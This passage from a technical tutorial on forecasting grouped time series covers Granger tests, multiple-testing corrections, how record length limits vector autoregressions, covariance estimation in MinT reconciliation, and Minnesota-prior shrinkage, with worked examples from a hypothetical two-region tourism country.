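The remedy is to correlate only what each series' own past leaves unexplained. In order, the forecaster should:

1. Remove trend and season, for example by taking changes from the same month a year earlier.
2. Fit a single-series model to each region, keep the residuals, and check that they have no autocorrelation left.
3. Correlate this month's residuals in one region with the other region's residuals from the same month, one month earlier, two months earlier and so on, in both directions.
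4. Compare the results with ±1.96/√T, the range that would contain 95% of the correlations between unrelated residuals.

If influence can run in only one direction, modeling the leading series and filtering both series with that model is enough. *Temporal correlation between malaria and rainfall in Sri Lanka* takes this approach and includes season in the rainfall model. The remaining correlation therefore shows whether unusually wet months precede unusually high malaria counts, rather than whether the rainy season precedes the malaria season.

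The two-region country, in which the south leads the north with a coefficient of 0.2, shows how much this changes the picture. These are the exact correlations, without sampling error:

| Months apart | Raw series, either region first | Residuals, south first | Residuals, north first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 |

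The raw correlations are the same in both directions, even though the north's past does not help predict the south. The residuals show the correct direction, but their lagged correlations are small. With ten years of monthly data, the limits are ±0.18, so the shared shocks would usually be obvious, but a lagged correlation of 0.10 would pass the limit in only about one record in five. The limits would narrow to 0.10 only with nearly 30 years of data.

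Larry Haugh proposed a joint test in 1976 that adds up the squared residual correlations over a range of lags in both directions. *Testing for independence between two covariance stationary time series* (Hong, 1996) recounts that David Pierce used it in 1977 and found little or no relationship between most of the economic series he studied, and that John Geweke later found that the test often had low power. In Hong's simulations with 100 observations and a same-period correlation of 0.2, Haugh's test detected the dependence in about 14% of samples, while a version that gives less weight to distant lags detected it in 36–39%. For forecasting, it is better to leave lag 0 out of the sum, because shared shocks alone can make the test significant.

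### The Granger test

A Granger test usually has more power against a specific link. To test whether the south helps to predict the north, the forecaster fits the northern equation twice, first with only the north's own lags and then with the south's lags added. Korfiatis (2026), in *grangersearch*, which describes a software package for running many such tests, gives the statistic as

F = [ (RSS₀ − RSS₁)/p ] / [ RSS₁/(T − 2p − 1) ],

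where RSS₀ and RSS₁ are the sums of squared residuals without and with the south, p is the number of lags and T is the number of months used. The first equation needs enough of the north's own lags. Otherwise, the south can appear useful merely as a stand-in for northern history that the model left out.

In the two-region country, the southern lag reduces the north's error variance from 75 to 72. Over 120 months this corresponds to sums of squares of about 9,000 and 8,640. With one lag,

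F = (360/1)/(8,640/117) = 4.9.

The 5% critical value is 3.9, so the link is significant, with a p-value of about 0.03. Because of sampling error, the test would detect this link in about 60% of ten-year records. The test does better than the residual correlation at lag 1 because last month's southern figure also reflects earlier southern shocks, while the residual correlations spread the effects of those shocks over many lags.

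For grouped series, a useful block test asks whether the regions help to forecast the total. The two regional equations add up to

a(t) = 36 + a(t−1) − 0.6 b₁(t−1) + e₁(t) + e₂(t).

Adding the north's lag to the total's own lag reduces the error variance from 153 to 144, which gives an F statistic of 7.3 over the same 120 months. In a larger collection, the forecaster could add the lags of several regions, but not all, and test their coefficients together.

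### How the tests can mislead

Checking every ordered pair among k series takes k(k − 1) tests. Ten series need 90 tests, which at the 5% level would produce about 4 or 5 false positives if no series helped to predict any other. Under the same conditions, the 77 Australian tourism regions need 5,852 tests and would produce about 293. Analysts can use theory to shorten the list, for example by testing only neighbouring regions or regions on the same touring route.

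For the tests that remain, the forecaster can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false links among those found. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

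Korfiatis tests all 12 ordered pairs among four Canadian labour-market series and finds four significant links, with p-values of 0.000003, 0.0003, 0.0127 and 0.0387. Only the first two remain significant under the Bonferroni correction, which sets a threshold of 0.0042. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction gives the same result, since the third p-value is just above its threshold of 0.0125. When set to try several lag lengths, Korfiatis's software runs extra tests and reports the lag length with the smallest p-value for each pair, so that p-value overstates the evidence.

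In *Discovering the Network Granger Causality in Large Vector Autoregressive Models*, Uematsu and Yamagata (2023) extend false discovery control to VARs with at least as many series as time periods. They estimate the coefficients with the lasso, a regression that sets many of them to zero, correct the bias this causes, and compute a t-statistic for each possible link. They then choose the lowest cutoff that keeps the estimated share of false links below a target. For example, with 90 possible links and a cutoff of 3, about 0.24 links would be expected to pass by chance alone. If five links passed, the estimated false share would be 0.24/5, or about 5%.

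A Granger test can find a link between two series because a third affects both. Suppose visitors' spending in the capital has variance 1 and is unpredictable. It affects the north one month later and the south two months later, and each region also has its own independent noise of variance 1. The north's past then reduces the south's error variance from 2 to 1.5, and the Granger test will find a link in a long enough record. But the capital's past reduces the error variance to 1, and once the model includes the capital, the north adds nothing. A test in a larger VAR that includes the capital can reveal this, but a pairwise test cannot. The larger VAR has more coefficients to estimate. The north's past is still useful for forecasting the south if the capital's figures are unavailable.

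*Data that are too coarse.* *One Thing Leads to Another (2026)*, a tutorial on causal discovery, notes that the Granger test assumes an effect takes at least one time step to appear. The lead-lag example, in which visitors tour the north one month and the south the next, shows what happens when this fails. Adding up the monthly figures turns most of the lead into same-period correlation:

| Data | Same-period correlation | Correlation of the south with the north one period earlier | Fall in the south's error variance from a VAR |
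|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Quarterly | 0.53 | 0.27 | about 10% |
| Annual | 0.73 | 0.07 | about 1% |

Visitors who tour the north in the first two months of a quarter reach the south within the same quarter, so in quarterly data only the third month's visitors can help predict the south's arrivals in the next quarter. A forecaster with monthly records should therefore run the test on the monthly data, even if the planners need only quarterly forecasts.

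A test on the full record can still be significant after a structural break has ended the link between two series. If the southern coefficient was 0.4 for five years and then fell to zero because a new airport let visitors fly straight to the north, a regression on all ten years would estimate it at about 0.2. A southern figure 10 below average would then lower the northern forecast by about 2, even though the link no longer exists. Estimating the coefficient separately on each half of the record can reveal such a change, although each estimate will be noisier.

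*Cointegration.* Two series are cointegrated if each wanders but some combination of them, such as the gap between them, does not. Differencing each series removes the wandering, but it also removes the level of the gap, which may be the best predictor available. Suppose

- b₁(t) = b₁(t−1) + 0.2 [b₂(t−1) − b₁(t−1)] + e(t)
- b₂(t) = b₂(t−1) + u(t),

with independent shocks of variance 1. The north closes a fifth of its gap with the south each month. Its monthly changes have a variance of 1.22, and an error-correction model, which includes last month's gap, reduces this to 1. A one-lag VAR on the changes reduces it only to 1.18.

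Lütkepohl notes that forecasters can fit a VAR to the levels of the series instead of differencing them. This keeps the gap between the series in the model, but the usual F-test may be invalid if the series wander.

### From a significant test to a better forecast

The F-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a link, not the size of the improvement. With 1,200 months instead of 120, F for the northern equation would rise from 4.9 to about 50, but the fall in error variance, which is what matters for forecasting, would still be 4%. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles (2025)* describes Geweke's 1982 measure of this fall, the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances, which here is ln(75/72) = 0.041. Each variance estimate should be the sum of squares divided by the number of months minus the number of coefficients, because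 even a useless predictor lowers the sum of squares.

The improvement also has to exceed the cost of estimating the extra coefficients. Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, derive the point at which the two balance. For one-step forecasts with a constant error variance and coefficients estimated from the latest T periods, the smaller and larger models are about equally accurate when

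fall in error variance = error variance × number of extra coefficients / T.

For the northern equation with one southern lag and 120 months, the right-hand side is 72 × 1/120 = 0.6. The fall of 3 is larger, so the lag is worth including. If the forecaster added 12 southern lags to be safe, the right-hand side would be 7.2 and the forecasts would get worse, even though the link is real. The error added by estimating the coefficients is somewhat smaller if the forecaster re-estimates the model as the record grows.

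A significance test applies a different criterion. An extra coefficient breaks even when its true value equals its standard error, and the test is then significant in about 17% of records. To be significant, the estimate has to be at least about twice the true coefficient or have the wrong sign, so in nearly all of those records adding the link makes the forecast worse. The test can also be too strict. A link whose coefficient is 1.5 times its standard error improves forecasts on average, but is significant in only about a third of records. The fall in residual variance can therefore help choose which links to test on held-out data, but it can't replace that test.

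### What each pattern suggests

If the residuals show lagged links and the fall in variance exceeds the error added by estimating more coefficients, a joint model is worth trying. It may not need every cross-region term. If only the south leads the north, a southern lag in the northern equation is enough. Weak links in both directions among many regions may instead come from a hidden common factor. The total's history could then replace the histories of all the other regions, as in the earlier example.

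If the residuals are correlated only within the same period, single-series equations are enough for the point forecasts, and the correlation matters only for the uncertainty of the totals. If the data are quarterly or annual, monthly figures may still show one series leading another, so they are worth checking first.

If there is neither kind of correlation, the forecaster can model the regions separately and treat their errors as independent when calculating the total's uncertainty. In a short record, though, finding neither is only weak evidence that no link exists, because the Granger test would miss the real link in the two-region country in about 40% of ten-year records.

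## How many series a record of a given length can support

In the two-region country, including the south's past in the northern equation adds one coefficient, and ten years of monthly data are enough to make that worthwhile. A VAR on a large collection puts lags of every series into every equation, and estimating all their coefficients can add more error than the links between series remove. Reconciliation is also limited, because MinT needs an estimate of the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors.

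### Counting the coefficients

With k series and p lags, each equation of a VAR has kp + 1 coefficients: p lags of each series and a constant. The k equations together have k(kp + 1). The shocks also have k(k + 1)/2 distinct variances and covariances. With two lags the numbers are:

| Series | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in all | Variances and covariances | Observations per coefficient, T = 40 | T = 100 | T = 250 |
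|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 6 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 35.7 |
| 10 | 21 | 210 | 55 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 101 | 5,050 | 1,275 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| 308 | 617 | 190,036 | 47,586 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last three columns show the length of the record divided by the number of coefficients in one equation. When this ratio is below 1, least squares has no unique solution. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the record perfectly, and they give different forecasts.

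The extra data in a larger collection does not help estimate the existing equations. Each new series adds T observations, but every existing equation then has p more coefficients and still only T observations of the variable it predicts.

The row for 308 series matches the data of Bertani and colleagues, who forecast Australian tourism for 77 regions and four purposes of travel. They consider 12 lags of each series because the data are monthly and seasonal. A full VAR with 12 lags would have 308² × 12 = 1,138,368 lag coefficients, or 3,696 per equation. Bertani and colleagues fit their models to windows of 96 months, but the first 12 months of a window only supply lags, which leaves 84 usable months. With 12 lags, 84 months could identify the coefficients of at most six series, and each equation would still have 73 coefficients, including the intercept.

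Seasonal lags account for much of the coefficient count. If the seasonal pattern is stable, 11 monthly indicator variables can replace the long lags. In a ten-series model, an equation with one lag of each series and these indicators has 22 coefficients, compared with 121 for an equation with 12 lags of each series.

Inverting the estimated covariance matrix of the shocks requires an even longer record of at least k(p + 1) + 1 usable periods, which is 151 for 50 series with two lags.

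### The error that estimation adds

The error of a VAR forecast is next period's shock plus the difference between the forecasts from the true and estimated coefficients. The shock comes after the record ends, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add.

The size of the second part follows from a property of least squares. If the shocks have variance σ² and the equation has n coefficients, the estimation error in the fitted values has an average variance of σ²n/T over the record. In a long record, the next period's predictors look much like past ones, so the same average applies to the forecast. With n = kp + 1, this gives the standard textbook approximation

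one-step MSFE ≈ σ² × [1 + (kp + 1)/T].

The approximation assumes that the series are stationary, that the model includes every lag that matters, and that the true coefficients do not change. It also assumes that the record is much longer than kp and that the coefficient estimates are independent of the values the forecast starts from.

For the two-region country with 120 months of data, the factor is 1 + 3/120 = 1.025. The VAR's MSFE for the north rises from 72 to 73.8, still below the 76.3 of a single-series autoregression with two estimated coefficients. For the south, where the northern lag is useless, the VAR's MSFE is 36.9, slightly above the autoregression's 36.6.

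The approximation fails when kp gets close to T. A formula for regressions whose predictors are independent normal draws gives an idea of how badly:

factor = (T + 1)(T − 2) / [T(T − kp − 2)].

Lagged values are not independent from month to month, so the formula is only a guide for a VAR. With 100 observations the two compare as follows:

| Coefficients per equation | Approximate factor | Factor with independent normal predictors |
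|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 21 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| 41 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| 81 | 1.81 | 5.50 |
| 91 | 1.91 | 12.4 |

With two lags, the approximation is good for three series and tolerable for ten. For 40 series, it implies that estimation nearly doubles the MSFE, but the increase is probably more than fivefold.

The fit to past data does not reveal this. Suppose a VAR of 20 series with two lags, and so 41 coefficients per equation, has a true error variance of 0.85 relative to single-series models with three coefficients each. Over 100 observations, the average squared residual is about 0.85 × (1 − 41/100) = 0.50 for the VAR and 0.97 for the single-series models, so the VAR appears to halve the error. But its forecasts have an MSFE of 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.20, against 1.03 for the single-series models.

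### The break-even length

The same approximation shows how long a record the VAR needs. Let r be the VAR's true error variance divided by that of a rival method, and let c be the number of coefficients in each of the rival's equations. The two methods are equally accurate when

r × [1 + (kp + 1)/T] = 1 + c/T.

Solving for T gives the break-even length:

T* = [r(kp + 1) − c] / (1 − r).

For 20 series with two lags and a rival with three coefficients, r = 0.85 gives T* = (0.85 × 41 − 3)/0.15, or about 212 observations. If the links between the series are weak and r = 0.99, T* is about 3,760. In monthly data, that is the difference between 18 years and 313 years. Other cases with two lags and c = 3 are:

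| Series | r = 0.85 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 73 | 393 |
| 10 | 99 | 339 | 1,779 |
| 20 | 212 | 719 | 3,759 |
| 50 | 552 | 1,859 | 9,699 |

The strength of the links matters as much as the number of series. Three series with weak links need a longer record than ten series with links that remove 5% of the error variance. A short record is enough when a link is very strong. In the lead-lag example, where the south follows the north by a month, r for the south is 0.36, and the VAR is better in almost any record long enough to fit it.

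Unneeded lags greatly increase the break-even length. For the northern equation in the two-region country, r is 0.96 and the break-even length is 22 months with one lag of each region. With 12 lags of each region and the same two-coefficient rival, it is 550 months, because the extra lags add 22 coefficients without improving the forecast.

The figures are too low where T* is not much larger than kp. For 20 series and r = 0.85, the formula for independent normal predictors gives a break-even length of 257 instead of 212. For 10 series it gives 124 instead of 99.

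The formula can also overstate the break-even length, T*. If the rival is MinT, c covers only the base forecasts and leaves out the accuracy lost by estimating their error covariances.

This arithmetic explains why a joint model can be less accurate than a simple forecast of the total, even though it cannot be when the process is known. Lütkepohl makes this point and adds that the forecaster also has to choose the lags and variables from the same short record. He cites a suggestion by David Hendry and Kirstin Hubrich to include only a few important components in the model for the total, or to summarize many components in a small number of factors. Under the first option, a two-lag VAR with the national total and two large regions has seven coefficients per equation, however many regions the country has.

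The limits above apply to unrestricted least squares. Penalties and priors relax them by pulling most of the cross-region coefficients towards zero, and a mixed-frequency model can sometimes supplement a short quarterly record with monthly data. Without these methods, a VAR can fail completely, as one did when Bertani and colleagues fitted it to Walmart sales with 36 usable months.

### The covariance matrix in MinT

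MinT leaves the base models small, but its error covariance matrix, W, has a row and a column for every series, including the totals. With m series, W has m(m + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 6,328 for the 112-series Australian tree. The version that also splits nights by purpose of travel has 430 series, so its W has 92,665 distinct entries.

The usual estimate is the sample covariance matrix of the models' past one-step errors. If the record has fewer periods than series, this matrix is singular (it has no inverse), so the usual formula for G does not work. A longer record does not guarantee a reliable inverse. *Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation for Urban Rail Transit Demand Prediction under Operational Disruptions* (2026) warns that the matrix can become ill-conditioned when there are many series and their forecast errors are strongly correlated. Small errors in its entries then cause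 large errors in the inverse.

The count of 6,328 overstates the problem for point forecasts, however. In its regression form, MinT needs one coefficient per gap for each bottom-level series, and the 112-series tree has 35 gaps, one for each aggregated series. Full MinT thus estimates 35 coefficients for each of the 77 regions, while a one-lag VAR on those regions estimates 78 for each. This form of MinT inverts only a 35 × 35 matrix, so it can work with fewer than 112 periods.

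Estimating the 35 coefficients still adds a lot of error. By the same reasoning as for the VAR, it multiplies the MSFE of each regional forecast by about 1 + 35/T, which is 1.36 for a 96-month record. The formula for normal errors gives 1.58. To offset a factor of 1.58, the ideal correction would have to remove more than a third of a region's error variance. In the lead-lag example, which favours MinT, it removed 11% of the summed MSFE.

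Even one gap can be hard to learn from. In the two-region country, the gap has a standard deviation of only 1.7, compared with 8.7 for the northern error. After 120 months, the standard error of the north's estimated coefficient is about 0.45, nearly as large as the true value of 0.5.

Bottom-up forecasts in this country have MSFEs that sum to 258, and ideal MinT lowers the sum to 256.5. Estimating the correction multiplies the 256.5 by about 1 + 1/T, so MinT needs about 171 months of data to beat bottom-up. The VAR has more coefficients but needs only about 40 months, because last month's tourist nights vary far more than the gap does.

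### Shrinkage and simpler weights

Forecasters therefore rarely use the raw sample covariance matrix for large collections. Li and colleagues list the usual alternatives, which differ in how much they estimate from past errors:

| Version | What it uses for W | Entries estimated for 112 series |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Identity matrix | 0 |
| Structural scaling | Diagonal matrix with the number of bottom-level series in each sum | 0 |
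| Variance scaling | Diagonal matrix of the sample error variances | 112 |
| Shrinkage | Weighted average of the sample covariance and variance matrices | 6,328, plus the shrinkage weight |
| Full MinT | Sample covariance matrix | 6,328 |

Structural scaling assumes that the bottom-level errors have equal variances and are uncorrelated, so that a sum of ten series has ten times the error variance of one. It is an option when no past errors are available.

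The shrinkage version sets

W = (1 − λ) × sample covariance matrix + λ × diagonal matrix of sample variances,

with λ between 0 and 1. This leaves the variances alone and multiplies every covariance by 1 − λ. If λ is above zero and every series has some error variance, the result has an inverse even in a short record. The usual rule, from Schäfer and Strimmer in 2005, divides the estimated sampling variance of all the correlations by the sum of their squares. Short records and weak correlations therefore lead to a large λ.

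Shrinkage reduces noise at the cost of some bias, and the bias can be large even when λ is small. The following table applies different values of λ to the exact W of the two-region country, so it contains no estimation error:

| λ | North | South | Total | Long-run sum of MSFEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full MinT) | 63.5 | 32.0 | 95.5 | 256.5 |
| 0.01 | 64.6 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 257.5 |
| 0.03 | 65.2 | 32.3 | 97.5 | 258.9 |
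| 0.5 | 65.8 | 32.4 | 98.2 | 260.8 |
| 1 (variance scaling) | 65.9 | 32.4 | 98.3 | 260.9 |

The base forecast for the north was 65. Full MinT lowers it, but a λ of only 0.03 raises it. With ten years of monthly data, the Schäfer–Strimmer rule would give a λ of about that size.

This is because the error in the total forecast is nearly the sum of the regional errors, so the two almost cancel in the gap, which has a variance of only 3 but would have a variance of 264 if the covariances were zero. Even slight shrinkage therefore makes the gap look much noisier than it is, which hides its relation to the northern error. Shrunken MinT still improves on the base forecasts, whose MSFEs sum to 264, but at λ = 0.03 it is slightly worse than bottom-up.

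### MinT on very short records

Steinmeister and Pauly (2024), in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*, tested how well shrunken MinT works on short records. They also proposed an iterative version that needs fewer covariances. It splits the tree into small families, each with one parent series and its direct components, and applies MinT to each family in turn, repeating the cycle until the forecasts stop changing. This usually takes several dozen to several hundred rounds. In a tree with four levels below the total, where every series above the bottom has three components, the iterative version reduces the covariance entries from 7,381 to 240.

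The first simulation used a tree of 15 series, eight of them at the bottom level, and 5,000 simulated data sets for each setting. The records had 15, 30 or 60 observations, of which the last 4, 4 and 8, respectively, were held out for testing. The shortest records therefore left 11 observations for estimating both the base models and 120 covariance entries. Each bottom-level series depended only on its own past, but the shocks were correlated across series.

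A second simulation used 500 data sets, each with a total and 510 series below it, 384 of them at the bottom level. The records had 30, 60 or 90 observations. The bottom-level series contained noise that cancelled out in the sums, so the aggregated series were easier to forecast. The table gives the change in root mean squared error, the square root of the MSFE, relative to base forecasts from exponential smoothing. The figures are averages over record lengths and forecast horizons, and negative values are improvements.

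| Method | 15 series | Large tree, all levels | Large tree, bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinT with shrinkage | −5.2% | +0.7% | +7.5% |
| Structural scaling | −5.7% | −2.9% | −1.6% |
| Variance scaling | −5.6% | −3.0% | −1.9% |
| Bottom-up | −5.3% | +9.4% | 0% |
| Iterative MinT, shrinkage estimated by family | −6.0% | −3.6% | −2.3% |

In the small tree, MinT and bottom-up are almost equal on average, as theory predicts for series connected only through shared shocks. Also as expected, MinT improves relative to structural scaling when the record is longer. For one-step forecasts from 15 observations, structural scaling lowers the error by 5.6% and MinT by 5.4%. With 60 observations, structural scaling lowers it by 5.0% and MinT by 6.8%.

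Even with shrinkage, MinT did not improve on the base forecasts in the large tree. The results were similar with ARIMA models. MinT raised the average error by 2.2%, while structural scaling lowered it by 3.3% and the iterative version lowered it by 4.2%.

MinT increased forecast error mostly at longer horizons. With exponential smoothing and 90 observations, it raised the bottom-level error by 1.2% one step ahead, but by 19.5% on average over the first eight steps. A longer record did not remove the problem, so a shortage of observations is unlikely to be the only cause. One possible cause is that MinT commonly uses the covariances of one-step errors for every horizon.

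Steinmeister and Pauly also report that MinT did best in the large tree with Gaussian process regression, a flexible method that predicts from similar past patterns. But for the two shorter record lengths, many of those figures match the figures from a different simulation, with 15 series, to the decimal, so they are poor evidence about large trees.

MinT's covariances were more useful when the base models were wrong. In a 15-series simulation with quarterly seasonality, automatic ARIMA often missed the seasonal pattern in short records. MinT lowered the average error by 20.7%, compared with about 15.6% for the iterative version and 8.6% for variance scaling. Models that miss the same pattern make correlated errors, and a diagonal matrix ignores those correlations.

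The paper also forecasts semiconductor sales for 110 product categories, some with as few as 24 months of history. The full matrix has 6,105 distinct entries. Over 68 one-month-ahead forecasts, MinT lowered the average error by 1.9% with ARIMA and 4.9% with exponential smoothing, more than any other method compared. This is a milder test than the simulations because the data go back to 1991 and only the newer categories have very short records.

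### Longer horizons and uncertain covariances

MinT needs a different covariance matrix for each horizon, and *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) calls estimating the matrices for longer horizons a significant challenge. A common shortcut is to assume that the h-step matrix is a multiple of the one-step matrix. The scaling factor then cancels out of the formula for G, so every horizon gets the same weights.

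This assumption fails in the two-region country because no single multiple fits both regions. Two steps ahead, the error variance of the single-series forecast is 1.23 times its one-step value in the north and 1.64 times in the south, where departures from the average last longer. Estimating the matrix directly from past h-step errors avoids the assumption, but those errors overlap in time and so contain less independent information.

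MinT's prediction intervals are also too narrow when W is estimated. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* that MinT reduces the variance of the forecast distribution as if W were known.

Their method, t-Rec, replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over possible covariance matrices. It works in three steps:

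1. It starts from a prior centred on the shrunken error covariances of simple forecasts that repeat the last value or the value from the same season a year earlier.
2. It updates the prior with the past errors of the actual base forecasts. A leave-one-out check on those errors determines how much weight the prior gets.
3. It averages over the possible matrices and keeps only coherent outcomes. The result is a multivariate t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution that MinT would give.

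The intervals also widen when the current gaps between the base forecasts are large compared with past ones. This fits the regression form of MinT, where an error in an estimated coefficient matters more when it multiplies a large gap. Ordinary MinT gives the same interval width whatever the gaps are. On three tourism data sets, t-Rec's point forecasts were about as accurate as MinT's and its prediction intervals were consistently better. The tests covered only one-step forecasts.

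Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, try to improve the point forecasts themselves. They set upper and lower bounds on each entry of the inverse covariance matrix, then choose the G that minimizes the worst-case weighted squared errors on past data within those bounds. They report more accurate forecasts than existing methods on five real data sets. Some of the improvement may come from dropping MinT's restriction that G S = I, rather than from allowing for uncertainty in W.

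Li and colleagues also reduce the number of free quantities in other ways. They can replace the diagonal shrinkage target with a covariance matrix built from a few common factors, which keeps the main correlations between the errors. They can also shrink the combination weights towards equality, or estimate the weights separately for each bottom-level series. In the 112-series tree, estimating them separately means combining 36 candidate forecasts for each region, so each covariance matrix is 36 × 36 and has 666 distinct entries instead of 6,328.

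## Fitting a vector autoregression to many grouped series

A full VAR on a large collection of series has too many coefficients to estimate reliably from most records. The forecaster can include fewer series or lags, or build in assumptions that keep most coefficients small. The choice of series comes first because it affects how the other choices work.

### Choosing the series

A VAR can contain the bottom-level series, or any other set of the same size from which the forecaster can calculate all the rest. It should not contain a total together with all its parts. In the two-region country, the shock to the total is the sum of the regional shocks, so the covariance matrix of the three shocks is

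```
        a    b₁   b₂
a     144    90   54
b₁     90    72   18
b₂     54    18   36
```

The first row is the sum of the other two, so the matrix is singular. Maximum likelihood and most Bayesian methods need its inverse, which does not exist.

Lütkepohl recommends leaving out at least one component. With the total and the north, the two-region system becomes

- a(t) = 36 + a(t−1) − 0.6 b₁(t−1) + e₁(t) + e₂(t)
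- b₁(t) = 28 + 0.2 a(t−1) + 0.2 b₁(t−1) + e₁(t).

With this month's values of 100 and 70, the forecasts are 94 for the total and 62 for the north, which leaves 32 for the south. These match the earlier VAR forecasts because changing the series loses no information.

Cross-cutting classifications can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose the agency splits each region's nights into holiday and business. In a VAR on the north, the south, all holiday nights and all business nights, the matrix is still singular because north plus south equals holiday plus business. This happens even though the VAR has four series, the same number as the bottom level, and none of them is the sum of others in the set. A VAR on the total, the north, all holiday nights and northern holiday nights would work, because the other series can be calculated from these by subtraction.

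A Bayesian prior can make the problem harder to notice. Some priors for the covariance matrix always produce an invertible estimate, even when the true matrix is singular. The software then runs without an error, but the simulated totals do not equal the sums of the simulated regions.

Once the forecaster shrinks the coefficients, equivalent sets of series no longer give the same forecasts. Suppose the shrinkage is strong enough to remove every cross-lag, the effect of one series' past on another series. A VAR on the two regions then gives the bottom-up forecasts of 65 for the north, 32 for the south and 97 for the total. A VAR on the total and the north gives 100 and 65, which leaves 35 for the south. Over a long run, the three MSFEs sum to 258 for the first VAR and 267 for the second. The bottom level is the better choice here, and Bertani and colleagues call it the most natural one in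 general. But if the regions follow a hidden common factor, a model that keeps the total's own past may lose less accuracy from shrinkage.

The restriction applies only to exact sums with fixed weights. Lütkepohl gives the European Union's unemployment rate as an exception, because it is an average of national rates with weights that change with the size of each workforce. A VAR can include the EU rate along with all the national ones, and the EU rate then adds information about the weights.

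### Transformations, season and lag length

Differencing preserves the sums, since the change in the total equals the sum of the regional changes. This also holds for changes from the same month a year earlier. Rescaling each series is also harmless if the forecaster reverses it before adding up the forecasts.

Logarithms do not preserve the sums, because the log of a total is not the sum of the logs. They are still useful when fluctuations grow with the size of the series, but the forecaster has to convert the forecasts back before summing them. Suppose the log forecasts convert back to 60 for the north and 40 for the south, with normal errors on the log scale that have a standard deviation of 0.2. These figures are medians, and the means are higher by a factor of exp(0.2²/2) = 1.02. The means are therefore 61.2 and 40.8, which sum to 102. Adding the medians would give 100, about 2% too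 low as a forecast of the mean. Simulating both regions jointly, converting each draw to nights and then summing across regions is safer. Small series with months of zero nights cannot be logged.

With a total and all its parts in the model, the matrix is no longer exactly singular once the series are in logs. But growth in the total is still close to the share-weighted average of regional growth rates, so the estimates would be very unstable.

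Monthly indicator variables are enough to model a stable seasonal pattern. If the pattern changes slowly, the forecaster can add each series' value from 12 months earlier to its own equation, but not to the equations for the other series.

The usual way to choose the number of lags is to minimise an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each coefficient to a measure of fit:

ln |Σ̂| + c × (number of coefficients)/T.

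Here |Σ̂| is the determinant of the residual covariance matrix, a single measure of the joint size of the errors. The constant c is 2 for the Akaike criterion and ln T for the Schwarz criterion. All candidate models must use the same months.

In a VAR with ten series and 120 months of data, each extra lag adds 100 coefficients. If the shocks are uncorrelated, an extra lag improves the Akaike criterion only if it lowers the residual variances by more than about 15% on average. The threshold for the Schwarz criterion is about 33%. Going from one lag to two would lower the variances by about 9% even if the second lag were useless. For a single series, the thresholds are only 1.7% and 3.9%. Using these criteria therefore often leads to very few lags in a large VAR, even if a few individual series need more.

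Shrinkage makes the number of lags less important, because it can keep the coefficients on distant lags small, but researchers still tend to use fewer lags in larger models. *Arctic Amplification of Anthropogenic Forcing* (2020), which models the Arctic climate with Bayesian VARs, uses 12 lags with 8 series and 3 lags with 18 series.

### The Minnesota prior

In Bayesian estimation, the forecaster starts with a prior, a probability distribution over each coefficient's possible values, and updates it with the data. The Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman introduced in 1979, assumes that a series depends mainly on its own past and that recent lags matter more than distant ones. It gives each coefficient a normal distribution. Gruber and Kastner (2022) explain in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* that the mean of this distribution is usually zero for stationary data. For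 data in levels, the mean for each series' own first lag is often one, so the starting point is a random walk.

They give the prior variances as

- λ₁ / r² for lag r of the series itself
- λ₂ σᵢ² / (r² σⱼ²) for lag r of series j in the equation for series i.

A small variance keeps the coefficient close to its prior mean. The forecaster normally sets λ₂ below λ₁, which shrinks cross-lags more than own lags. Dividing by r² shrinks the second lag more than the first. The σ² terms are error variances from single-series autoregressions, and their ratio adjusts for differences in scale. This adjustment matters in grouped data, where a capital city can have a hundred times as many visitors as a remote region. A coefficient of 0.2 on the capital's past visitors would be enormous in the remote region's equation but ordinary in the equation for a region as large as the capital.

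The effect of λ₂ is easy to calculate for the southern lag in the northern equation. Suppose least squares on 120 months happens to give the true coefficients, 0.4 on the north's own lag and 0.2 on the south's. The sampling variance of the southern coefficient is 72/(120 × 75) = 0.008, where 75 is the part of the south's variance that the north does not explain. The single-series error variances are 75 and 36, so the prior variance is v = λ₂ × 75/36. If the prior leaves the other coefficients free, the new estimate is

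0.2 × v / (v + 0.008).

With only 24 months, the sampling variance would be 0.04 instead. The results are:

| λ₂ | Prior standard deviation | Southern coefficient, 120 months | Northern forecast, 120 months | Southern coefficient, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | – | 0.200 | 62.0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.193 | 62.1 | 0.168 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.145 | 62.8 | 0.068 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.041 | 64.4 | 0.010 |
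| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 64.9 | 0.001 |

As λ₂ falls, the north's own coefficient rises from 0.4 towards 0.5 and the forecast approaches the single-series model's 65. The prior therefore allows anything from a full VAR to separate autoregressions. A given λ₂ shrinks the coefficients more when the record is short.

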